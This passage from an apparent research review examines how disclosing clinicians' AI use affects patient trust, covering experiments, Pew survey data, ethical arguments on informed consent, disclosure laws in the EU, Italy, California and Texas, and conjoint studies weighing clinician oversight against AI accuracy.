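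These results do not contradict the advertising experiment. Mentioning AI in an advertisement lowered trustworthiness by about 0.3 standard deviations, but the Utrecht study, with roughly 100 people per group, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 or more.

Visible AI even helps in some consultations. In the second German eye-clinic experiment, the program that only highlighted features had this effect. In the simulated ultrasound by Kim and colleagues, participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 when an AI monitored the scan and 4.61 without one. The lower rating may have a cause unrelated to AI, since the technician without AI had to stop and consult a reference book.

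Patients' reactions also depend on whether the AI agrees with the doctor. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which 135 American adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. When an AI assistant agreed with Dr. Alex, participants found the doctor's assessment more credible. When the assistant disagreed, they perceived more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier. Someone who only reads an advertisement saying that a doctor uses AI doesn't learn of any case in which the AI confirmed the doctor's view.

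### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | How they learned of the AI | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues (2025) | 1,276 US adults online | Advertisement | Advertisement without AI | Willingness to book down 0.29 to 0.46 points out of 5 |
| Chen and Cui | 1,762 US adults online | Short doctor profile | Profile without AI | Intention to seek help down 0.64 to 0.80 points (converted to a 5-point scale) |
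| Cavalier and colleagues | 1,455 members of a US health system's panel | Note on a reply | Reply with no note | Satisfaction down 0.09 points out of 5 |
| Zondag and colleagues | 398 Dutch hospital panel members | Description of a consultation | Physician deciding alone | No significant overall change in trust |

The drops are largest where people know least about the doctor. Someone reading about Doctor M has almost nothing to judge except the use of AI, whereas someone reading a reply can judge the reply itself. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment, supports this explanation. Participants found advice from a nurse more credible than the same kind of advice from AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive affected its credibility more than the source did.

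The outcome measures differ as well. People can easily turn down an unknown doctor when others are available, and in the advertising experiment AI for diagnosis lowered willingness to book by 0.40 standard deviations but perceived competence by only 0.22. Parents of a baby with suspected sepsis are unlikely to be comparing doctors. Differences between the participants may matter for a similar reason. The Duke and Utrecht participants had volunteered to help hospitals where most of them had been treated, while the online participants had no ties to the doctors they rated.

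How much the AI's task matters is less clear. The type of task made no significant difference in the advertisements, and neither did the seriousness of the topic in the messages. But in the eye clinic, a program that suggested a diagnosis lowered trust in the physician. Perhaps the task matters only when patients can picture how the doctor uses the program, which they cannot do from a phrase in an advertisement.

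Attitudes may also have changed between studies. The Utrecht data are from April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. The four studies differ in all these ways at once, so it is impossible to tell from them how much each difference contributes.

### Should doctors therefore keep quiet?

One physician interviewed by Mansi and colleagues would avoid telling patients that an AI tool had helped with a decision, because doing so might advertise that "I'm no better than the computer I sit in front of". The physician wanted to protect patients' trust.

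Lower ratings after disclosure do not by themselves justify this policy, partly because patients may find out. In *The transparency dilemma*, which covers 13 experiments outside medicine, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. But trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use.

A simple calculation shows when silence would pay, if trust were all that mattered. Suppose disclosure lowers a patient's trust by d, discovery lowers it by a larger amount e, and a share q of patients discover the truth. Average trust is higher under silence only if

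q × e < d

If patients lose twice as much trust when they discover that AI was used as when they are told, saying nothing preserves more trust on average only while fewer than half of them find out. If they lose five times as much, the limit is one in five. No experiment has measured these losses for patients and their own doctors. A single doctor might keep discovery rare, but that would be harder for a hospital that uses AI for thousands of messages.

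A stronger argument for silence would be that disclosure makes patients behave in ways that harm them. *Study Reveals Dangerous Flaw in AI Symptom Checkers* (Bartsch, 2026) reports some evidence of this. Researchers asked 500 people to describe symptoms of an unusual headache or flu, and told them that either a doctor or a chatbot would read the description. Descriptions for the chatbot were less useful for judging urgency and averaged 229 characters, against 256 for the doctor. But the chatbot replaced the doctor as the reader in this study, so a clinic would have to let patients believe that a doctor was reading their descriptions to get the fuller ones.

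Philosophers disagree about whether clinicians owe patients disclosure, regardless of its effect on trust. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that they do when AI recommends treatment, because without disclosure patients cannot make an autonomous choice or exercise a right to refuse AI involvement, and may be unaware of risks to their safety and privacy. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?*, rejects four arguments for such a duty, based on risk, patients' rights, autonomy and materiality. Hatherley also warns that mandatory disclosure could help those responsible avoid accountability when misuse of a system harms a patient. Rejecting the duty is different from recommending that clinicians hide AI use, and Hatherley's argument does not depend on patients' ratings.

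The ratings bear on materiality, the idea that doctors should disclose whatever would matter to a patient's decision. If people become less willing to see a doctor after learning about AI, then AI use evidently matters to them. Their reluctance is therefore a reason to disclose, although it also tempts doctors to stay silent. But people can choose doctors for bad reasons, and doctors need not disclose a fact merely because some patients would react to it. The case for disclosure depends largely on whether patients' reaction to AI is a prejudice or a reasonable response to something they cannot check.

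Cavalier and colleagues favour disclosure. They consider the loss of satisfaction too small to be a barrier, and argue that hiding relevant facts would widen the imbalance of power between patients and clinicians. They think letting each patient decide whether to receive this information is reasonable but hard to put into practice.

### What people believe when nobody mentions AI

Another argument against not telling patients is that they may rate an unlabelled message more highly because they wrongly believe a doctor wrote it, which would make the rating a poor standard for judging disclosure.

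The Duke results fit this reply, since satisfaction did not differ significantly between having no note and having a note identifying a human author. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human author unless told otherwise, but they did not ask participants what they had assumed.

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested the idea more directly, using everyday rather than medical messages. Their 647 American participants read an email from "Alex", such as a thank-you note or a job application, and rated Alex on traits like sincerity and diligence. One group got no information about how Alex had written it. The others read that Alex had written every word, that AI had generated the whole message, or that either was possible.

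On a standardised scale, Alex scored 0.39 as a known human writer and −0.94 as a known AI user. With no information the score was 0.43, practically the same as for the human writer. When participants read that they could not be sure, it fell to 0.13. Zhu and Molnar treat this last score as a weighted average of the two known cases, which gives an estimate of how likely people thought AI use was:

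implied probability of AI = (human score − uncertain score) ÷ (human score − AI score)

The result is about 19 per cent, yet 46 per cent of the same participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. People who got no information seem not to have considered AI at all, which is slightly different from believing that Alex wrote the email unaided. Either way, they formed a better impression than they would have if they had known the facts.

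In the experiment by Chen and Cui, by contrast, a doctor whose profile did not mention AI scored well below Doctor M, who did not use it. With moderate use as the AI case, Zhu and Molnar's formula implies that participants saw a 45 per cent chance that the first doctor used AI. Participants may really have suspected that an ordinary doctor uses AI, or they may have given Doctor M extra credit for rejecting it, in which case the formula does not apply. A false belief that the work is purely human therefore explains ratings of messages better than ratings of doctors' profiles.

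For medical text, the clearest evidence comes from the label experiments by Reis and colleagues. Every answer was a ChatGPT draft that a physician had edited, so the label crediting both was roughly true and the label crediting only a physician was false. Participants gave answers with the false label higher ratings for reliability and empathy.

People who rated identical words lower after learning about AI were arguably making a mistake if they were rating the quality of the advice. This argument is weaker for ratings of empathy or feeling cared for, because a patient may value a kind message partly as a sign that her doctor took time over it. If the doctor only approved a draft, she is left with a false belief about the doctor, however good the text is.

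Patients who wrongly assume that a human wrote the advice are unlikely to discover the mistake by reading more closely. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, even licensed mental health clinicians did little better than chance at telling AI advice from an expert's, and they gave higher ratings to whatever they believed an expert had written. The advantage of not disclosing AI use may shrink as people grow more suspicious. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* cites an experiment in which replies labelled as human seemed less empathetic the more readers believed that AI had edited them. If that suspicion spreads, doctors who write every word themselves will also seem less empathetic.

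### The wording patients prefer

Cavalier and colleagues also asked participants to rank five ways of disclosing AI use, and 893 did so. The favourite, which 33 per cent put first, was also the shortest: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." The researchers were introducing it in their own health system but did not test whether it reduces the loss of satisfaction.

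This wording may be popular partly because it discloses so little. It names the doctor as the writer and does not mention AI. If the message were a ChatGPT draft with minimal edits, this wording would leave much of the false belief in place. Softer language may not protect trust anyway. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust still fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output.

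A note could instead tell the patient that AI drafted the reply and the doctor checked and changed it. In the label experiments, a similar description scored no better than one naming AI alone, so the note probably would not restore the lost ratings, but it would let patients know whose work they are judging.

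## Disclosure as a requirement

Doctors who expect lower ratings for admitting they use AI have a reason not to mention it, so patients who want to know may need a rule requiring disclosure. Supporters of such rules make three claims: people want doctors to tell them about AI use, people accept AI more readily when a rule guarantees that they will be told, and people react better to a disclosure if they know the doctor had to make it. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one does little to support the others.

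### How to test each claim

Researchers can ask a representative sample whether they want AI use to be disclosed. A vignette experiment can also show what makes people want disclosure. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) reports such an experiment on AI-supported writing. The researchers varied details such as the purpose of the text and how the writer used AI, and asked how necessary disclosure was.

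Testing whether guaranteed disclosure makes AI more acceptable requires an experiment that varies the disclosure rule. All participants could read about an eye clinic where a program examines patients' photographs. Half would also read that the hospital requires physicians to tell every patient when the program has examined their photographs. Participants would then rate how willing they are for the program to be used. A conjoint experiment could include the same policy as one feature of a clinic, alongside accuracy and waiting time.

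To test how people react to compulsory disclosure, researchers would have every participant read that the physician used the program and disclosed this. Some participants would also read that the law required her to disclose it, and others that she chose to. Any difference in trust between the groups would then come from the reason for the disclosure, because the program and the physician's words about it would be the same.

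### What Americans want to know

The best evidence that people want to be told when AI is used comes from a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports the answers of 3,488 people chosen to represent all US adults. Seventy-two per cent said it was extremely or very important that a healthcare provider tell them about using AI in their care, and only 7 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important.

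| Should a provider tell you if AI is used to … | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse medical scans | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Make a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Explain lab results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Take notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% | 9% |
| Order prescription refills | 64% | 25% | 10% |
| Schedule an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

A third of respondents saw no need for notice about scheduling, so people were not just saying yes to everything. But nobody had to weigh notice against a longer appointment or another form to sign, and support might have been lower if they had.

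Many people want more than to be told that AI is used in their care. Sixty-three per cent wanted more say over whether it is used, while 21 per cent were comfortable with the say they had. A disclosure rule alone would not satisfy the larger group, because telling a patient that a program has already read her scan gives her no more control over its use.

Sixteen per cent of respondents said that a provider had ever used AI in their care, 37 per cent said none had, and 46 per cent were not sure. Of this 16 per cent, 32 per cent understood poorly how the provider had used it, and 22 per cent understood very or extremely well. Most respondents were therefore predicting what they would want, because they did not know of any use of AI in their own care.

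People who trust their doctor may care less about disclosure. Some of the Belgian prostate cancer patients interviewed by Koshmanova and colleagues saw AI as part of the physician's own work. One compared it to a plumber's tools, which he would never ask about. Another wanted to be told, so that he would know AI had influenced the physician's opinion. The physicians in the study were also divided.

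### Does a guarantee make AI more acceptable?

A disclosure requirement might make patients who dislike uncertainty more comfortable with AI in general. If doctors follow the rule, patients who hear nothing can infer that AI probably played no part in their care. Suppose doctors use AI in 50 of 100 visits. If they mention it in only 5 of those, 95 patients hear nothing, and AI played a part in the care of 45 of them (47 per cent). If a rule leads doctors to mention it in 45 of the 50, only 55 patients hear nothing, and AI played a part in the care of 5 of them (9 per cent).

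A rule could also have the opposite effect. People may take a compulsory notice as a warning, since the notices they know from medicines and cigarettes are often about risks.

Researchers seem not to have tested which effect is stronger. In *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 discrete choice experiments on AI in health care. They sorted the 163 features varied in these experiments into 13 categories, such as effectiveness, privacy, explainability and cost. No category is specifically about disclosing the use of AI, although a broad one such as governance could conceivably include a related feature. Perhaps the closest feature concerned consent to the use of personal data. Respondents in an Australian experiment on radiation therapy valued it at about US$2, the lowest of any feature.

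This may be partly because participants in a choice experiment learn about the AI in each option, so they already have the information that a disclosure rule would give them. Researchers can avoid this problem by describing a clinic's general policy instead of a particular visit, but they have mostly varied other things. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a conjoint study of 3,000 Americans, varied data quality, performance, governance and clinician oversight. The vignette experiments in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* varied the information on a label for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat, so they tested disclosure of facts about the system rather than a promise to tell patients about AI.

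The Pew figures cannot fill this gap, because a survey of people's preferences does not show whether getting what they prefer would make them more accepting. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with 40 news readers, trust fell only when a note about AI use was detailed, yet about two-thirds of the participants said they preferred detailed notes. Readers may want details because the details could lower their trust.

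A disclosure rule may also change how people use AI, which a scenario study of patients would miss. *When Transparency Changes Creativity*, from Rhine-Main Universities, describes experiments in which people made images with an AI generator under different disclosure conditions. It argues that creators who expect a label worry that audiences will underestimate their contribution, and that this worry affects how much of their own creativity they put in. A physician who must disclose might similarly do more of the work herself, which could benefit patients, or stop using a helpful program, which could harm them.

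### Do people react better when disclosure is compulsory?

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports that people trusted those who disclosed AI use less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The 13 experiments had more than 5,000 participants. According to the University of Arizona, students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work*, an article about the research, adds that trust fell even when people already knew that AI was involved.

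These results count against the idea that a legal duty makes disclosure harmless. Trust fell in both cases, though the loss may be somewhat smaller in one of them. The settings were also mostly classrooms, offices and businesses, where people may see AI as a way to avoid work. A patient might judge a physician differently if the program offers a second check on her eyes.

Schilke and Reimann's later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), offers an explanation that would also account for why requiring disclosure helps so little. They think that when people learn that someone used AI, they find the work less typical of how such work is done, then doubt that person's commitment to it, and then doubt that the result reflects that person's own judgement. In their example, a personnel manager admits using ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates, and her colleagues may feel that she has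 avoided judging the candidates herself. A vignette experiment supported this sequence, and so did a replication.

If that is right, people mostly object to the AI use, not to the motive for disclosing it, so telling them that the law required the disclosure does not address their objection. It may even deprive the physician of the credit for candour that she could earn by volunteering the information. Over time, though, a disclosure rule could make AI use seem more typical, because patients would hear about it from every doctor who uses it.

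A disclosure rule that patients trust might also widen the gap between doctors who use AI and doctors who do not. In Chen and Cui's experiment, the gap was nearly twice as large when the other doctor's profile stated that he did not use AI as when it did not mention AI. If patients know and trust the rule, a doctor's silence tells them that he does not use AI. To test whether compulsion softens the reaction to disclosure, researchers should therefore directly compare doctors who must disclose with doctors who choose to. If they instead compared each with a silent doctor under the same rule, they could mistake a change in how patients interpret silence for a change in how patients react to disclosure.

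Schilke and Reimann warn that when only some people comply with a disclosure rule, those who do can lose others' trust, which can encourage the rest to hide their use of AI. A hospital that adopts a disclosure policy but never checks compliance would therefore penalise the doctors who disclose.

### The argument from informed consent

A disclosure rule could be justified even if it did nothing for acceptance, because patients may be entitled to the information. The argument that depends most on experiments is the one from materiality. Findley and colleagues defend a version that Hatherley sets out in order to reject it. It has three premises:

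1. Clinicians must disclose information that is material to a patient's decision.
2. Information is material if learning it would lead a substantial number of patients to decide differently.
3. Learning that a clinician used AI would lead a substantial number of patients to decide differently.

It follows that clinicians must disclose AI use, and that a patient who was not told has not given informed consent.

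American law has two standards for deciding which facts are material and must therefore be disclosed by clinicians. Drabiak (2022) explains in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* that one standard is based on what a reasonable physician would disclose and the other on what a reasonable patient would want to know. An experiment on patients does very little to establish which facts are material under the physician standard.

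Hatherley argues against the premise that patients' reactions determine what is material. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment on learning that their doctor is gay. Under this premise, gay doctors would then have to reveal their sexuality, which is plainly wrong.

A defender can reply that only reasonable reactions count. This works, but experiments alone can then no longer settle the matter, because someone has to judge which reactions are reasonable. Hatherley thinks that aversion to AI is unreasonable, since algorithm aversion is by definition an irrational bias. But avoiding an algorithm is irrational only if the algorithm does better than the alternative, and a patient often cannot know whether it does. She could also reasonably worry about how her doctor uses the program, given how often wrong advice misled the wound clinicians.

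The empirical premise is that patients would decide differently if they knew about the AI use. Hatherley wrote that there was no evidence of aversion to people who use algorithms, as opposed to the algorithms themselves, but there is now. Schilke and Reimann found lower trust in people who disclosed AI use, and in several experiments people became less willing to book a doctor who uses it.

Choosing a doctor is different from consenting to a treatment. In the first German eye-clinic experiment, the physician's use of AI made no significant difference to whether people would follow her advice. In a better test, researchers would offer patients a specific treatment, randomise whether patients learn that AI contributed to the recommendation, and count how many accept. If 90 of 100 patients accept without the information and 84 of 100 accept with it, the researchers still have to decide whether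 a difference of six percentage points is "substantial".

Hatherley's remaining objection, borrowed from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, is that doctors draw on many sources they never mention, such as half-remembered lectures and their last 30 patients, so it is unclear why AI should be singled out. One answer is that patients already assume their doctor relies on training and experience, so silence about these misleads nobody. Judging by the Pew figures, many patients do not assume that she also relies on a program. But once everyone expects doctors to use AI, disclosing it may tell patients nothing new, and the argument from materiality would no longer apply to routine uses.

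Many writers prefer disclosure that depends on what the AI does. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) would require individual notice of a chatbot, a risk estimate for the particular patient or a ranked list of treatment options, but not when AI corrects the grammar of a text that a clinician has approved. The public seems to want more disclosure, since 56 per cent of Pew's respondents wanted notice even about scheduling.

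Disclosure does little for patients who object to AI but have no alternative. The philosophers Ploug and Holm defend a patient's right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. Hatherley replies that hospitals would then have to run parallel systems with and without AI, which could take resources from other care. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) takes the middle position that clinicians should respect a refusal when a clinically reasonable alternative exists.

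### What the law now requires

Philosophers still disagree about disclosure, but the EU and American states have adopted rules that require it in different situations. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires notice when a person interacts directly with an AI system. It is separate from the Act's human oversight duty, which does not apply yet. Italy's Law 132/2025 goes further. Article 7, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* describes it, requires that patients be told whenever AI is used in their care.

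The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information. Each message must include instructions for reaching a human and a disclaimer that AI generated it. The law took effect on 1 January 2025. It exempts messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed, according to BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*.

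Two Texas laws require disclosure of AI use to patients. Under Senate Bill 1188, as passed by the Texas Legislature, a practitioner who uses AI for diagnostic purposes "must disclose the practitioner's use of that technology" to patients. Pierce, in *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*, explains that diagnostic use includes treatment recommendations based on a patient's records, and that physicians had to comply from 1 September 2025. Each violation can carry a penalty of between $5,000 and $250,000. House Bill 149, in force since 1 January 2026, covers patients who interact with an AI system themselves. According to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, these patients must receive written notice by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

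On their wording, the rules would apply to three common situations roughly as follows.

| Must the patient be told? | EU, Article 50(1) | Italy | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program suggests a diagnosis to the physician | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI drafts a clinical message and a physician reviews it | Probably not | Probably | No | Only if AI also helped with diagnosis or treatment |
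| A chatbot answers a patient's clinical question without review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The physician in the eye clinic would have to mention her program in Houston or Milan, but these rules would not require it in Los Angeles or Berlin. Yet 81 per cent of Pew's respondents wanted to be told when AI analyses a scan, far more than wanted to be told when it is used for scheduling.

California's exemption also covers messages like those in the Duke study, where physicians checked and lightly edited ChatGPT's replies. Lawmakers may have reasoned that human review makes notice unnecessary. Patients do not seem to agree, since adding a physician to the AI label did not improve ratings of medical advice in the German experiments.

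Researchers could use the differences between states to test whether a guarantee makes AI more acceptable. They could compare how patients' attitudes changed in Texas after September 2025 with how they changed in a similar state that has no such rule. The comparison would work only if Texans knew about the law, so the researchers would also have to ask whether they did.

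## How override and disclosure weigh against accuracy

A hospital with a limited budget may have to choose between paying a physician to check an AI program's results and paying for a more accurate program. Unlike an experiment that varies one safeguard at a time, a conjoint experiment can show which option patients would prefer, because its participants often have to give up one advantage to get another.

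### How choices become trade-offs

Suppose a researcher shows people many pairs of eye clinics and randomises each feature separately. On average, the clinics with a physician will then be just as accurate and as quick as the clinics without one. The researcher can therefore measure the effect of the physician by comparing how often people choose each kind of clinic. This measure is the average marginal component effect, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) credits to Hainmueller and colleagues:

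effect of a physician = average of (chance of being chosen with a physician − chance of being chosen without one)

The average covers all combinations of the other features in the experiment. If people choose 60 of every 100 clinics with a physician and 40 of every 100 without one, the effect is 20 percentage points. These two shares are marginal means, a measure that *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) also describes.

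The effect is also an average over people, so a feature with an effect near zero may still matter to some of them, as *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns.

To find out how much accuracy would make up for the loss of a physician, researchers usually fit a utility model. It gives each clinic a score:

score = (a × accuracy) + (b × physician) + similar terms for the other features

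Here "physician" is 1 if there is one and 0 if there is not. The scores then predict the choice:

chance of choosing clinic A over clinic B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two clinics with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. Researchers look for the weights, a and b, that best fit the choices people made.

In an example with invented weights, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.08 to a clinic's score and a physician adds 0.6. Clinic A has a physician and a program that is right in 90 per cent of cases, so it scores 7.2 + 0.6 = 7.8. Clinic B has no physician, but its program is right in 95 per cent of cases, so it scores 7.6. The model predicts that 55 per cent of people would choose A. B would be equally attractive if its program were 0.6 ÷ 0.08 = 7.5 percentage points more accurate than A's, or right in 97.5 per cent of cases. If A's program were right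 in 95 per cent of cases, B's would need to be right in 102.5 per cent, so even a perfect program could not make up for the missing physician.

This calculation assumes that people value a physician equally whether the program is excellent or poor. They may well value a physician more when the program is poor, and a single exchange rate would then be misleading.

### A rash and a photo booth

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In each imagined visit to a medical facility, a professional directed them to a booth that photographed the rash, and an AI model made an initial diagnosis. Participants compared six pairs of visits, choosing the one they would prefer in each pair and rating their trust in each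 diagnosis from 1 to 5. They knew that every visit used AI and that all cost the same.

The researchers varied six features. Three were the AI's performance, the presence of a clinician, and the information about training data. The other three were approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, certification by the local hospital, and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious American medical centre.

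| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
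| AI trained on data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | +7.8 |
| AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy people | No information about the data | No significant change |

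Having a clinician raised the likelihood that people would choose a visit by 18.4 percentage points. The paper describes this as "18.4% more likely", and Healthcare Purchasing News repeated the figure in that form. About half of the visits had a clinician, and participants had to choose one visit from each pair, so they must have chosen about 59 per cent of the visits with a clinician and 41 per cent of those without. In relative terms, they were about 45 per cent more likely to choose a visit if it had a clinician.

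The trust ratings followed almost the same pattern, except that an AI as good as a general practitioner raised trust more than a clinician's presence did. Participants' explanations also fit the estimates. After their first choice, 26 per cent mentioned the AI's performance and 23 per cent the clinician.

Bracic and colleagues intended the clinician to represent a human who can evaluate, modify or reject the AI's recommendation. But participants read only that a clinician was or was not "present during the visit", so the 18.4 points do not measure the value of an override right. The descriptions also did not include whether the clinician formed an independent opinion, which mattered to patients in the German eye-clinic experiments.

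Some of the preference for a clinician may be a preference for accuracy. Participants were told only how well the AI performed without a clinician, so they could reasonably expect a visit with both to produce fewer mistakes.

The results on training data concern disclosing facts about the system, rather than disclosing that AI was used. People were about as willing to choose an AI trained on a skewed group as one whose training data they knew nothing about. They may have assumed the worst when they had no information, or many may not have seen why the data mattered, although such programs can be less accurate on some skin tones than on others. Disclosing the skew did not measurably reduce acceptance compared with saying nothing, whereas doctors who mention using AI often lose some trust.

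### Eight facts on a label

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what a label for an AI device should tell patients. Their 340 American participants imagined that a clinician had recommended the smartwatch app for irregular heartbeats. In each of 16 pairs of labels, participants chose the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use.

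| Difference between the labels | Effect on trust (percentage points) | Effect on acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval: mentioned or not | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Accuracy: high or low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Oversight by the patient's clinician: mentioned or not | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care: mentioned or not | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Data sharing: patients opt in or opt out | 9.0 | 10.9 |
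| Endorsement by medical experts: mentioned or not | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Testing: external or internal | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Safety checks: proactive or reactive | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Oversight had the largest estimated effect on whether people would use the device, but its effect may not be larger than that of accuracy. The 95 per cent interval for oversight is 15.0 to 20.8 points, which overlaps with the interval for accuracy (12.7 to 17.1).

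Oversight here meant that the patient's own clinician had verified the device's results. Verifying results is closer to having the final say than merely being present, though a clinician who verifies them may still lack the power to change them. Zhu and colleagues compared labels that mentioned oversight with labels that did not, rather than with labels saying that nobody would check. All the labels advised patients to talk to their doctor after an alert, so some people may have assumed that a doctor would check the result anyway. The experiment therefore measures the value of telling patients about oversight and may understate the value of oversight itself.

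The effect of mentioning oversight varied widely between patients. It raised acceptance by 25.3 points among people who knew little or only something about AI, and by 9.6 points among those who knew it well. The increase was 30.1 points among people aged 55 or over and about 13 or 14 points among younger people. The age and knowledge groups probably overlap, and the researchers compared many groups, so it is too early to conclude that demand for oversight will fall as people get used to AI.

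The same participants also rated four labels one at a time, which is closer to what happens when a doctor recommends a single device. Oversight multiplied the odds of greater willingness to use the device by 1.47, high accuracy by 1.59 and regulatory approval by 1.73. Information about the benefit over usual care made no difference, although it had been worth 15.6 points when people compared labels side by side.

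One explanation is that comparing two labels draws attention to their differences. Another is that Zhu and colleagues, when analysing the single labels, adjusted for how credible and useful people found each one. If information about benefits persuades people by making a label more credible, this adjustment would remove part of its effect.

### What recurs across 28 experiments

Most other conjoint experiments on medical AI also find that people care about how well it works. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 28 experiments, published between 2021 and 2026, that each had from 39 to more than 2,000 participants. Most studied the general public, and the rest studied clinicians or patients. The reviewers divided the experiments into 30 applications, such as screening for skin cancer. Effectiveness, which includes diagnostic accuracy, was the most important feature in 17 of the 30.

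The features researchers include most often are not the ones that matter most to participants. Of the 163 features in the review, 60 concerned usability and 45 performance. The way the AI presents its results appeared 27 times, almost as often as effectiveness (28), but it was the least important feature in nine applications. This pattern was less clear for decision support than for diagnosis. Clinicians also valued quick responses and ways of interacting with the AI.

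Human involvement is hard to rank because the review splits the relevant features between "interaction", which counts as usability, and "responsibility", which counts as an ethical concern. In an Australian experiment on radiation therapy, members of the public valued having AI assist clinicians rather than work autonomously at US$79, the highest value of any feature. For the 82 professionals surveyed by the same research group, an assistive role was worth 32 minutes of their time, the lowest value of any feature, while keeping accuracy at its current level was worth 111 minutes. Professionals may care less about the AI's autonomy than patients do, but the two surveys can't settle this because they offered different features and one measured value in money, the other in time.

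Zhang and colleagues also checked the studies against a 26-item list of what such experiments should report. On average, the studies reported 84 per cent of the items, with a range of 50 to 100 per cent. All of them explained their purpose and features. Only 14 of the 27 papers adequately described how they randomised the survey, and only 10 identified which effects their design could estimate. The list measures reporting, so a gap does not prove that the researchers did anything wrong. But without these details, readers cannot tell whether a design could separate, say, the value of a physician from the value of a physician alongside a poor program.

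### Why the rankings disagree

*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict the finding that performance matters most. Its 1,027 respondents, all Danish adults, chose repeatedly among three AI systems for diagnosis or treatment planning, and could reject all three. Whether the physician or the system was responsible for the decision accounted for 46.8 per cent of the total importance, the quality of the explanation for 27.3 per cent, testing for discrimination for 14.8 per cent, and performance for 6.6 per cent.

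These percentages come from a calculation that *Attributes in stated preference elicitation studies on colorectal cancer screening* sets out step by step:

importance of a feature = (highest weight − lowest weight for that feature) ÷ (sum of these differences for all features)

A feature's importance depends on the best and worst versions that participants see. The worst system in the Danish survey was as good as a physician, and the best was significantly better. Ploug and colleagues left out systems that were worse than physicians because they did not expect hospitals to introduce them. They acknowledge that including such systems would probably have made performance more important.

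A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the published average weights, the gap between the physician and the system being responsible is 3.80, the gap between the best and worst performance is 0.59, and the gaps for all features add up to 7.90. Responsibility therefore accounts for about 48 per cent of the total and performance for 7 per cent, close to the published figures. If the survey had also included an AI that performed worse than a physician, with an invented weight 4 below that of an AI as good as a physician, the gap for performance would be 4.59 out of a total of 11.90. Performance would then account for 39 per cent and responsibility for 32 per cent, so their ranking would reverse even though nobody's preferences had changed.

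The rash experiment shows the same dependence in the opposite direction. Performance had the largest effect there partly because some visits offered an AI worse than a general practitioner. Improving the AI from that level to a general practitioner's gained 19.1 points, but improving it further to better than a specialist gained only another 13.4, less than the 18.4 points for having a clinician. A hospital would probably not install a program that does worse than a general practitioner. If such programs are excluded, the American results look much more like the Danish ones, because a human then adds more than any further improvement in the AI.

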